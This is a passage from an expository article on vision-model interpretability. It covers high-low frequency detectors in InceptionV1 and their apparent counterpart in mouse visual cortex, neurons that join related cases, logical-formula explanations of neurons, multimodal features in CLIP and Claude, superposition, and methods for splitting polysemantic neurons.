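| Coarse | Fine | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fine | Fine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A uniform texture cancels itself out, however strong it is, so the neuron responds only to a change in the right direction. Schubert and colleagues note that the columns of weights resemble the Sobel filter, a hand-designed filter for finding edges. The resemblance makes sense because these neurons respond to changes in texture roughly as an edge detector responds to changes in brightness. Rotating the weights produces a detector for another angle, and Olah and colleagues use this circuit as their first example of how families of rotated detectors form.

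The factorisation may also explain why the fine-textured sides of the optimised pictures contain only greens and magentas. The high-frequency factor responds slightly to bright green and magenta, so the optimiser may have added these colours for a small gain in activation. Someone with only the pictures might have wondered whether the neurons detect colour.

The two factors may look so clean partly because of how Google's engineers designed InceptionV1. The network passes the output of conv2d2 through a narrow intermediate step before mixed3a applies its spatial weights, and that step is very similar to a factorisation. Schubert and colleagues raise this possibility, but report that similar factors appear in networks without the narrow step.

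The article also reports that some earlier neurons don't fit the two-factor account neatly. One example, conv2d2:181, responds to a contrast between textures, as the rejected hypothesis requires. If 3a:70 used that contrast, the weights between the two neurons should form a positive stripe down the middle of the patch, where the texture changes. Instead they follow the same pattern as those of the other high-frequency neurons, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. So even this neuron seems to contribute mainly by detecting fine texture. It is hard to judge how much the exceptions matter because the article doesn't report how much of the weights the two factors reproduce.

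### How the next layer uses them

To find out why training would produce neurons that detect a change in frequency, Schubert and colleagues looked at the next layer, mixed3b. They ranked its neurons by the overall size of their weights from these high-low frequency detectors, and found that eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries. They call this "by far the primary" use, though eight is fewer than half, and other neurons in the layer use the detectors for bumps, notches, line-like and curve-like shapes, and textures.

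Neuron 3b:345 detects vertical boundaries. High-low frequency detectors excite it along a vertical line. Its input from them is the sum of the last two columns in the table above, so it makes little difference which side is fine. It also receives input from detectors of edges, colour contrasts and line ends. An ordinary edge detector needs a change in brightness, but 3b:345 can combine several kinds of evidence that one object ends and another begins. A change in texture is useful evidence in photographs because the background is often out of focus.

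Neuron 3b:314, which detects double boundaries, is strongly excited by high-low frequency detectors at some angles and inhibited by them, through negative weights, at others. The inhibition effectively requires the surface to continue unbroken in that direction. From mixed4a onwards, the same information contributes to detectors of more complex object shapes.

So the boundary label is a fair description of the neurons' main use, even though it failed as a description of their inputs. The watermark and the MP3 player contain the cue without a boundary, but 3b:345 also receives other cues that can offset a misleading one.

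### The same neurons in other networks

A strange feature in one network could be an accident of its training. Olah and colleagues speculated that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks, which they call *universality*. High-low frequency detectors are one of their main examples, though in 2020 they described the evidence as anecdotal.

Schubert and colleagues found such detectors in three more image classifiers. They measured a layer's depth by dividing its index by the total number of layers.

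| Network | Depth at which the detectors appear |
|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | about 33% |
| InceptionV4 | about 33% |
| AlexNet | about 29% |
| ResNetV2-50 | about 29% |

In each case these are single neurons, not combinations built to imitate the ones in InceptionV1. The exact angles vary, but each network has a family that covers the full circle. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, the researchers found candidates for three directions.

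Neurons that look similar in different models are fairly weak evidence that the models learned the same feature. Olah and colleagues point out that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would fire on many of the same photographs despite being importantly different. They wanted researchers to characterise a feature properly in several models and then show that the same weights produce it in each. Schubert and colleagues partly did this by factorising the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a residual network. In each model, they found one factor for fine texture and one for coarse, with nearly opposite spatial weights.

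That is better evidence than a resemblance between pictures, but all the networks are convolutional and learned to classify photographs. The article also doesn't report a systematic search that could have counted failures. The narrow range of depths is striking, though four networks are too few to support a strong conclusion.

Olah and colleagues trained a network as another test for *Naturally Occurring Equivariance*. They forced half of its neurons to come in sixteen rotated copies each and left the rest invariant to rotation. Its accuracy was "abysmal" because they made no effort to tune it, but it learned counterparts of several neuron families from InceptionV1, which they count as a successful prediction. They compared layer mixed3b, so the result covers boundary detectors and curve detectors but not the high-low frequency detectors one layer earlier.

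### Two-part neurons in the mouse

Olah and colleagues also suggested a much harder test, which is to find a feature in artificial networks that is unknown in biology and then look for it in a brain. Finding it there would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate for this test.

In March 2026, Bernstein Network's *How mice see* reported that researchers had found neurons with a two-part receptive field in the mouse visual cortex. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the scene that can affect it. The popular report *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*, from Neuroscience News, covered the same finding. The underlying paper, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* by Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), mentions the detectors in artificial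 networks, but neither report does.

Ding and colleagues used a method close to feature visualisation. On the first day they showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of visual processing. Overnight they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response. They used these networks to find the image that should excite a neuron most, and then 20 more images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at or above 85% of the maximum. On the second day they showed these images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the measured response to the 20 varied images averaged 75% of the response to the image predicted to excite the neuron most.

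For many neurons, the varied images agreed in one part of the receptive field, which required a specific pattern in a specific place, and differed in the other, where almost any crop from a particular texture would do. To test this interpretation, the researchers built new images from the fixed pattern plus random crops of the texture. These drove the real neurons at 86% of the level of the original varied images, compared with 31% for images that used shifting texture throughout.

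In 76.5% of the neurons, the variable part also had the higher spatial frequency. The researchers then replaced each bird and its background in photographs with striped patterns. In the model, 99.1% of neurons responded most to a patch containing a boundary. The two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated versions of the textbook cell types, which detect edges in brightness, responded most to a single uniform pattern.

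Ding and colleagues draw the link themselves. In their discussion they write that the combination "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors, citing Schubert and colleagues, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may share this way of detecting boundaries. The parallel holds for the division into two parts, the usual difference in frequency, and the apparent connection with boundaries. In other respects the match is looser:

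- In InceptionV1, the coarse side responds to coarse texture in general. In the mouse, the coarse side usually needs a specific pattern, and replacing that pattern with random patches of photographs cut the response to 55%.
- The difference in frequency defines the fifteen neurons in InceptionV1, because researchers grouped them by it. In the mouse it is a strong tendency, and roughly a quarter of the neurons don't show it.
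- Schubert and colleagues traced the weights that produce the response. Ding and colleagues examined a reconstruction of the connections in a mouse's cortex, but with only 19 input neurons, and they asked whether neurons become more tolerant of variation from one to the next. How separate inputs might combine into a two-part neuron is something they leave for later work.

The evidence for the two-part structure is good, since the researchers confirmed it in living animals and got similar images from a different model architecture. The evidence about boundaries is weaker, because the researchers ran those tests only on the model. The model could also have added some of the resemblance, since it is a convolutional network, the kind of system in which high-low frequency detectors form. But when the researchers put simulated textbook cells through the same procedure, the preference for higher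 frequency in the variable part almost disappeared, which is evidence against this.

It is less clear that the finding meets the standard set in *Zoom In*. Researchers found the artificial detectors first, but Ding and colleagues weren't testing a prediction. They searched for whatever kinds of tolerance the neurons might have and noted the parallel afterwards. The result supports the idea that both systems use differences in frequency to separate objects from backgrounds, but it doesn't yet show that they use the same circuit.

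Ding and colleagues measured how much each neuron's images could vary. The scores formed a continuous range between those of the simulated textbook cells, with no separate cluster, though the team argues that a simple blend of those cells can't account for the two-part structure. Neuroscience News goes further than the paper by announcing a third type of neuron and saying that the team "shattered" the old model.

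Findings in mice may also not hold for other animals. Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues, in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, contrast the complex spatial structure of mouse neurons with the simpler striped receptive fields of primates. Ding and colleagues say researchers should look for two-part neurons in monkeys. For humans, they cite only behavioural evidence, from a 1986 experiment in which people often saw the region with the higher spatial frequency as the object rather than the background.

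## Units that join several related cases

The boundary neuron 3b:345 responds to a boundary regardless of which side has the finer texture, because it adds the outputs of detectors for both arrangements. Olah and colleagues call this pattern *unioning over cases*, and it can produce neurons that are multifaceted without being polysemantic.

### Edges and greys

The simplest example is in the second layer of InceptionV1. The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and *Gabor filters*, which are small patches of light and dark stripes that fire when an edge matches them in angle and position. A Gabor filter that fires on an edge with its dark side on the left won't fire if the sides are swapped. But the filters almost always come in pairs, with the weights of one being the negative of the other's. If the weighted sum for one filter is s, the sum for its partner is −s. Leaving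 out constant terms, a neuron in the next layer that adds the two outputs computes

ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |s|

Some neurons respond equally to an edge and to the same edge with light and dark reversed. They add the outputs of two opposite filters, whose weighted sums are s and −s, after ReLU has set any negative sum to zero. An edge with s = 3 and the reversed edge with s = −3 therefore both give 3. Without ReLU, the two sums would cancel to zero. No single filter could respond equally to both edges, because reversing the edge changes the sign of the filter's sum. Neurons that combine filters in this way are called *complex Gabor* units and resemble the "complex cells" of the visual cortex. They take input from several Gabor filters at similar angles, so they also tolerate small shifts in the edge's position.

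In a black-and-white detector, the union covers the things that silence the neuron. Earlier colour detectors mostly compare one colour with its near opposite, such as blue with yellow. In layer mixed3a, some neurons fire where there is no colour at all. Almost all their large weights are negative, and the neurons compute roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...). One way to write this is

a = ReLU(b − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − …)

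where c₁, c₂ and so on are the activations of colour detectors, the w's are positive, and b is a positive constant that lets the neuron fire when the colour detectors are quiet. One strong colour is enough to bring the activation to zero. The images that excite such a neuron need not share any object, shape or texture. A person who looks for something present in all of them could easily miss that what they share is an absence.

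### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet classifiers have to tell about a hundred kinds of dog apart, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. One circuit, which spans four layers, ends in neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right.
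2. At each step, units in each pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the difference between them.
3. Neurons at the end have positive weights from both pathways, so either one can make them fire.

A simplified version has one unit per pathway. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. With full mutual inhibition, the left unit computes L = ReLU(l − r), the right unit computes R = ReLU(r − l), and the final neuron adds L and R.

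| l | r | L | R | Final neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final neuron computes |l − r|, the same function as the complex Gabor unit. It fires when exactly one orientation is present, an exclusive or (XOR). Olah and colleagues say only that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties, so its inhibition may be far from complete.

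The network could have reached a similar result more simply by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training instead produced a network that detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then joins them. The positions of the weights also fit their account. Some units in the pathways that detect a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. At the union step, the regions where left-facing and right-facing heads excite the final neuron extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts converge on the same point. This alignment would be hard to explain if the two cases had merely ended up in the same neuron.

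This evidence is mostly about structure. The parts of a head also influence the final neurons through more direct connections that bypass the two pathways, and the essay doesn't say how much of the response comes from each route. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account in a later article by editing the weights. They also suggested rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles to see whether the response holds as the head turns.

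### Describing neurons with logical formulas

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated a more limited task, which is to describe the inputs that excite a neuron by a formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They extended an earlier method, Network Dissection, which gives each neuron the single concept that fits it best. Their vision model was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, and they studied the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer. For each neuron:

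1. Enlarge the map of its activations to the size of the image, and mark the positions with the highest 0.5% of activations across the dataset.
2. Compare the marked area with the areas that people have labelled with each of 1,105 concepts, which include scenes, objects, parts and colours.
3. Keep the ten best concepts, extend each with another concept by AND, OR or NOT, and keep the ten best formulas that result.
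4. Repeat up to a chosen length, here ten concepts.

The search, known as a beam search, scores formulas by *intersection over union*:

IoU = (area that both the neuron and the formula mark) / (area that either marks)

The score is the number of pixels that both the neuron and the formula mark, divided by the number that either marks. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, a formula marks 150, and they share 50, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. The average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, a gain of 68%. For example, Network Dissection labelled neuron 106 "bullring", which scores 0.05. A longer formula that includes bullrings, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excludes football fields scores 0.17.

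The formula only lists the cases, and a person has to decide whether they belong together. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 fell into three groups. Fifty joined concepts with related names, such as different kinds of tower. Ten detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 28 had formulas that looked like lists of unrelated things, but those things seemed to share a visual property. For example, the neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label.

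A missing label can make an orderly neuron look polysemantic or like a detector of something else. In layer mixed3b of InceptionV1, for example, the Network Dissection label that best fits neuron 372 is "cat", but the neuron appears to detect left-pointing whiskers.

An average score of 0.099 leaves most of the area unexplained, and longer formulas can raise the score without revealing anything about the neuron. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, ran a similar search on untrained networks and still got formulas, typically unions of common colours such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". They found the same default formulas for the weakest activations of trained neurons, so a formula for weak activations often means only that the neuron isn't responding to anything in particular.

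The proportion of polysemantic neurons also depends on which activations one counts. La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and found a formula for each range. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. They counted a neuron as polysemantic unless its formulas were related across all five ranges. By this definition, about 85% of 128 neurons were polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found among the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective, and the higher figure may partly reflect weak activations with little meaning. The difference is still a good reason not to treat 31% as a fixed property of vision networks.

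Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards combinations that score poorly at first. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that is certain to find it. With overlapping concepts, beam search returned a different formula from this search for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet, another image classifier. The gains in score were small. For the ResNet neurons on which the two searches disagreed, the average rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

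Even a formula with the best possible score can mislead. For one neuron, beam search found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron detects ball pits except those in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so that exception is untested. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which fits the data equally well without the untested exception.

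### One idea in photographs, drawings and words

A dog-head neuron joins cases that still look fairly alike. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe neurons in CLIP whose cases look less alike. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images from the internet with their captions. In the part of CLIP that processes images, neuron 244 responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the written word "spider". By contrast, a neuron for human faces in InceptionV1 barely responds to drawings of faces or to text.

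Goh and colleagues call such neurons *multimodal* and regard them as extreme examples of multifaceted neurons. They classified 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer by looking at pictures optimised to activate each neuron, the images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when drawn as images. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and could not interpret the remaining 6%. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure runs from 64% to 88%.

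These neurons respond to "one idea" only in a loose sense, and Goh and colleagues compare them to topics. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The researchers labelled about 650 images, including some that activated the neuron less strongly, and more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. A neuron for East Africa responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity. The researchers suggest that a flag is stronger evidence of a region than ethnicity is, but rarer. If so, the neuron joins these cases because they are all evidence of the same region, although its top images would show only the national symbols.

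Different forms of an idea also appear to have the same effect on CLIP's output. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, an announcement of the same work, describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers made the model classify a photograph of a dog as a piggy bank by adding such text to it. This is better evidence that the neuron's grouping affects the model's output than a resemblance between its top images would be, though the text may also have affected other neurons.

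*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports neurons of this kind in a transformer trained only on text and later connected to image input. Changing these neurons' activations could remove concepts from the model's captions.

### Eyes in typed characters, drawing code and prose

A language model can also receive a picture as text. ASCII art builds a picture from typed characters, and SVG uses code to specify the position, size and colour of shapes. An eye might be an "@" in ASCII art and a line of code for a small circle in SVG. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found learned features in Anthropic's Claude models that respond to the same subject in both formats. One feature in Haiku 3.5 fired on the eyes of ASCII and SVG faces, and on prose about eyes in several languages. The researchers had removed all comments and descriptions from the drawings,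 so the feature could not be responding to a label. Using sparse autoencoders trained on a middle layer, they found similar features for mouths, ears, and whole dogs and cats in models up to Sonnet 4.5.

Because "@" also appears in email addresses, the researchers tested how much context the eye feature needs. An "@" alone didn't activate it. In the ASCII face, one underscore, the slashes of a forehead and two "@" signs were enough. In the SVG face, a circle for the head had to come first. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the activation disappeared, probably because these models process text from left to right, so the activations on the eye tokens can't depend on the face that follows.

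The same thing happened with a human-made SVG drawing of a dog. The code defined the nose before the eyes, and the researchers found no active nose feature. When they moved the nose after the eyes, a nose feature appeared, so the model's interpretation of the same circle can depend on the order of the code.

The features also fired on the wrong parts of drawings. In another dog drawing, the eye feature fired somewhat on the ears and nose. When the researchers moved the lines of code for the mouth and tail away from those for the eyes, the mouth feature fired most strongly on the dog's red collar. Tarng and colleagues compare this to people seeing faces in clouds. They don't know whether the collar activated the feature because of its shape or because its code was close to the code for the eyes.

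To test whether such features also affect what the model draws, the researchers gave the base version of Sonnet 4.5 an SVG smiley and asked for another in a similar style. They chose features that responded to ordinary sentences about a concept, then steered the model with them. Lowering a "say smile" feature turned the smile into a frown, with a straight mouth at intermediate strengths. Steering with the same feature also produced a frown in ASCII. Raising a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. These results are fairly strong evidence that the model uses some of the same information for prose and drawings, because features selected from prose changed the drawings in the expected way.

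Steering worked better with features that promote particular output tokens than with features that respond to a concept in the input, so the success with "say smile" doesn't show that the eye feature has the same influence on drawings. Tarng and colleagues call their results preliminary and have not investigated how these features become active. Nobody has yet traced how one of these features joins its different cases, as Olah and colleagues did for the dog heads.

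### Are the cases built and used together?

We can test whether a unit's cases are related by checking whether the network builds them together and whether later units use them together. A list of inputs isn't enough to tell.

Positive weights from two groups of inputs are not enough to pass the first part of the test, because neuron 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron, must also have such weights, since it fires on both. The dog-head circuit differs in how its cases are related. Its two pathways mirror each other, inhibit each other at every step, and meet with the snouts aligned.

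Checking whether the network uses the cases as one requires looking at other neurons as well. A later unit receives a single number from the neuron, which doesn't show which case produced it. If that number is enough for the later unit to function, the unit uses the cases as one. If the unit also needs input from other neurons to distinguish the cases, the network is keeping them apart despite storing them together. InceptionV1 keeps cases apart in this way when it spreads a car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

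The test works less well near the output. Mu and Andreas found a neuron that supports the scene label "clean room" and also detects ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the model's answer to "clean room". In the last layer before the output, each neuron has one weight to each label, so igloos and clean rooms push the answer in the same direction even if they are unrelated. The same change didn't cause this error in other networks, which suggests a quirk of this model. But the neuron might respond to something like pale, smooth surfaces, which the dataset may not label, much as it had no label for vertical rails.

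Networks sometimes learn relations from their training data that a person would reject. Mu and Andreas also studied a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One neuron responded to words such as "couch", "inside", "home" and "eating", and pushed the model towards "contradiction". When the first sentence said that five women sit around a table doing crafts, the model correctly classified "they sit around a table" as following from it. When the researchers added "near a couch" to the second sentence, the model output "contradiction", though the first sentence just doesn't mention a couch. A shortcut in the training data unites the words this neuron responds to. CLIP has similar associations, including an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America. The test can show that a network relates two things, which can be useful for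 finding bias, but it can't show that the relation is justified.

The hardest cases are what Goh and colleagues call *conjoined* neurons. One CLIP neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another responds to actors and velociraptors. The words in each group look partly alike, but the neurons also respond to other things associated with each meaning. Such a neuron might join its cases for written words but not for photographs, and so pass the test for one kind of input and fail it for the other. Goh and colleagues suggest that the overlap could be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet tell the words apart, or that it could make storage more efficient. They haven't ruled out coincidence, since each concept has so many associations that some are likely to overlap by chance.

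## Unrelated meanings in one neuron, and how to separate them

In layer mixed4c of InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. Olah and colleagues describe it as pure. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs, rather than using it to build another car detector.

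Mixed4c has a neuron for cars alone, and cars and dogs share neurons only afterwards, so the sharing doesn't seem to come from difficulty detecting them separately. Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate" and call this superposition. They believe it lets the network save neurons for more important tasks. As long as a car and a dog don't appear together, a later layer can still tell which of them made the neurons fire. This is plausible, but they don't measure how well later layers recover either signal.

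### Three features in two neurons

A very small network is enough to show how this recovery works. Suppose two neurons have to store three features with strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, none of them negative. Give each feature a direction of length 1, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations h of the two neurons are the sum x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃, which gives

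neuron 1 = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

neuron 2 = 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃

These neurons have no ReLU of their own, so their activations can be negative. Neuron 1's activation rises with the first feature and falls with either of the others. Neuron 2 doesn't respond to the first feature, and its activation rises with the second and falls with the third. Neither neuron corresponds to a single feature, and someone looking only at neuron 1 couldn't tell the second feature from the third, because both lower its activation by the same amount.

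A later layer can read feature i by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and applying ReLU:

yᵢ = ReLU(dᵢ · h)

Any two of the directions have a dot product of cos 120° = −0.5. If only the first feature is active, the three results before ReLU are x₁, −0.5x₁ and −0.5x₁. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the readout is exact. If the first two features are active, the first result is x₁ − 0.5x₂ and the second is x₂ − 0.5x₁. When the two features are equally strong, each result is half the true value.

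| Active features (strength 1) | Neurons 1 and 2 | Before ReLU | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Unequal strengths can be worse. If the second feature is twice as strong as the first, the first disappears from the readout altogether.

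How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present in one input in a hundred, independently of the others. Then only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one, so the network can store three features in two neurons with little interference. If each feature is present half the time, 57% of those inputs contain more than one, and the arrangement is nearly useless. This is why explanations of superposition assume that features are *sparse*, meaning that few are active at once.

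The other requirement is room for many directions. An angle of 120 degrees works here only because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. In larger layers, the directions can be almost perpendicular, so that each barely affects the others. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Chan explains in the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Picking random corners of a high-dimensional cube centred on the origin generally gives directions that are close enough to perpendicular. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore hold far more features than neurons, if few features are active at a time.

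The 120-degree arrangement resembles the small models in Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, the standard reference on the subject. Chan suspects that these models get an important detail wrong by penalising even small amounts of positive interference, which real networks presumably learn to ignore. He points to work at Google DeepMind in which sparse autoencoders that round small values to zero outperformed ones that don't.

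### Mixed neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. Under this hypothesis, features correspond to directions, and there are more features than dimensions. Chan wrote the post because many researchers conflate the two terms, although a neuron can have several meanings for other reasons.

The simplest alternative is that the features aren't aligned with individual neurons, as with the wheel direction (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier example. If a second feature has the direction (−0.8, 0.6), both neurons look polysemantic. The two directions are perpendicular, so rotating the axes recovers both features exactly, no matter how often they occur together. No rotation can do this for the three features above, because two dimensions allow only two perpendicular directions.

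ReLU favours the neuron axes, but Chan suggests several reasons why training might still leave features off them. Training may settle on a messy solution that is almost as good as the best one. Sparse features make this more likely, because mixing two of them causes errors only when both are present, which happens too rarely to affect the weights much. Features that often occur together may also end up sharing a neuron. For example, image datasets contain traces of cameras and photo editing that people don't notice but that may connect seemingly unrelated pictures.

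A calculation may also require a mixture. One way to multiply two numbers is to use

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

A network can approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons. Chan trained a network of four neurons to multiply, and it learned something close to this. Some of its neurons respond to the sum x + y, so a researcher who varied x and y separately would find that either one can make such a neuron fire. The neuron would seem to have two meanings, but its only meaning is the sum, which the researcher hadn't thought of.

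In Chan's other alternatives, features are not directions. Researchers at the company Conjecture multiplied the activations of a layer in InceptionV1 by a constant, which changes their size but not their direction. This could change the network's label for a photograph from "cougar" to "fire screen", so direction can't be all that matters there. In theory, a network could also memorise its data in something like a lookup table, with no meaningful features. Chan thinks the known examples of such networks are too contrived for training to produce.

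He has not demonstrated polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and he thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers see. The car circuit shows that the network mixes a pure feature into other neurons, but not that the layer holds more features than neurons, which superposition requires. A single circuit could look the same if the features were merely not aligned with individual neurons.

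### Sorting images by what drives the neuron

Whatever the cause of the mixing, a neuron that responds to both dogs and mazes must get its input from somewhere, and the earlier neurons that detect fur are probably not the ones that detect the walls of a maze. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use this difference to split a neuron. They tested the method on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. For each neuron k, the steps are:

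1. Take the 100 images from the ImageNet test set that activate the neuron most.
2. For each image, compute the contribution of every neuron i in the layer below as Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ. This multiplies the earlier neuron's activation by the rate at which neuron k's activation changes with it.
3. Divide the resulting lists of contributions into two groups with k-means, a method that assigns each list to the nearest of a fixed number of averages.
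4. Treat the average of each group as a "virtual" neuron, and assign any new image to the nearer one.

Comparing images by their contributions to a neuron, rather than by activations, excludes parts of the image that don't affect the neuron. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 from a fur detector, 3 from a maze detector and 0 from a sky detector. A dog under a blue sky might activate the three detectors at 4, 0 and 5, and a maze under the same sky at 0, 3 and 5. The activations overlap because both images activate the sky detector. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of 8, 0 and 0 for the dog and 0, 9 and 0 for the maze, which don't overlap.

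Dreyer and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that groups images by the activations of the neuron's own layer. Those activations reflect everything in the image, not just what the neuron responds to. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but some of its images also contained aeroplanes or boats, so the earlier method overestimated how much the images differed in what activated the neuron.

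To score the groups, the researchers cropped each image to the part that mattered for the neuron and used CLIP to turn each crop into a list of numbers, with similar crops getting similar lists. In a good grouping, the lists are close together within each group and far apart between groups. By this measure, the groups based on contributions were clearly better than those based on activations. They were almost as good as the groups used as the ideal, which were made by sorting the crops directly with DINOv2, a separate vision model. The same trends appeared with three, four or five groups.

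Foote found a similar advantage for text in GPT-2 small. Grouping examples by the vector that enters the MLP layer gave a median distance of 0.31 within groups and 0.63 between them. Grouping them by that vector multiplied by the neuron's input weights gave distances of 0.21 and 0.73.

These results are good evidence that contributions can separate a neuron's cases, but k-means will return two groups for any neuron, even one with a single meaning. Some of the neurons that Dreyer and colleagues split have clearly unrelated meanings, such as lipstick and boars. Another responds to white spots, either on dark round objects or on birds' wings, and one could reasonably call that a single property.

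A deeper problem is that images can activate a neuron through different pathways without having unrelated meanings. The dog-head neurons of InceptionV1 receive input from two mirrored pathways, so sorting their images by contributions could easily separate heads that face left from heads that face right. The groups would reflect a real difference in the network, but the neuron would still be multifaceted rather than polysemantic. Distances in CLIP can't settle whether the meanings are related either, because they measure how similar the crops are according to another model. Dreyer and colleagues say that controlled tests or human judgements would be a valuable next step.

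### Rewiring a mixed channel

A virtual neuron is a label for images. The network still contains one neuron, so researchers can't directly optimise a picture for only one of its meanings. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) therefore change the network by splitting *channels*. A channel is the set of copies of one neuron at all positions in the image.

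They first look for channels that are relevant to two different ImageNet classes. A channel counts as relevant to a class if it contributes more than a set share of the class score in enough of that class's images. For each of the two classes, the researchers average the contributions from the layer below to the channel. They then compare the two resulting lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common. If the similarity is below 0.5, they call the channel polysemantic. For example, channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 is relevant to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", with a similarity of 0.47. A channel that detects fur in two breeds of dog should have a high similarity and not be called polysemantic.

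They then insert a new layer below the channel and divide its inputs. Let a be the total input from earlier channels that matter mainly for clocks, b the total from those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and s the total from the rest. The original channel receives a + b + s. The new layer has three channels in its place:

- The first loses the cauliflower connections and computes a + s.
- The second loses the clock connections and computes b + s.
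- The third loses both and computes s.

The original channel now adds the first two and subtracts the third:

(a + s) + (b + s) − s = a + b + s

As long as ReLU comes after this addition, the rest of the network receives the same signal as before. Sparse autoencoders don't have this advantage, because they only approximate the activations they replace.

Hesse and colleagues used training images to decide which connections to cut and separate validation images to test the result. They applied the method to every channel in the second-to-last layer that met their definition, and measured the new channels' average activation as a percentage of the original's:

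| Images shown | First new channel | Second new channel | Third new channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The split works on new images, where each new channel responds to one class and barely or negatively to the other. Some of this success is expected, because the researchers chose channels whose inputs for the two classes already differed. The optimised pictures are a more independent check. The picture for the original channel 1660 shows parts of clocks and cauliflowers together, while each new channel's picture shows mostly the class it responds to. A faint cauliflower pattern remains in the clock channel's picture, perhaps because the two channels still share some connections.

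The method depends on class labels, so it can't separate two meanings that occur within the same class, and it may work less well in earlier layers, where features correspond less closely to classes. It also separates only two meanings at a time, although Hesse and colleagues expect that repeating it would separate more.

### Choosing the number of meanings

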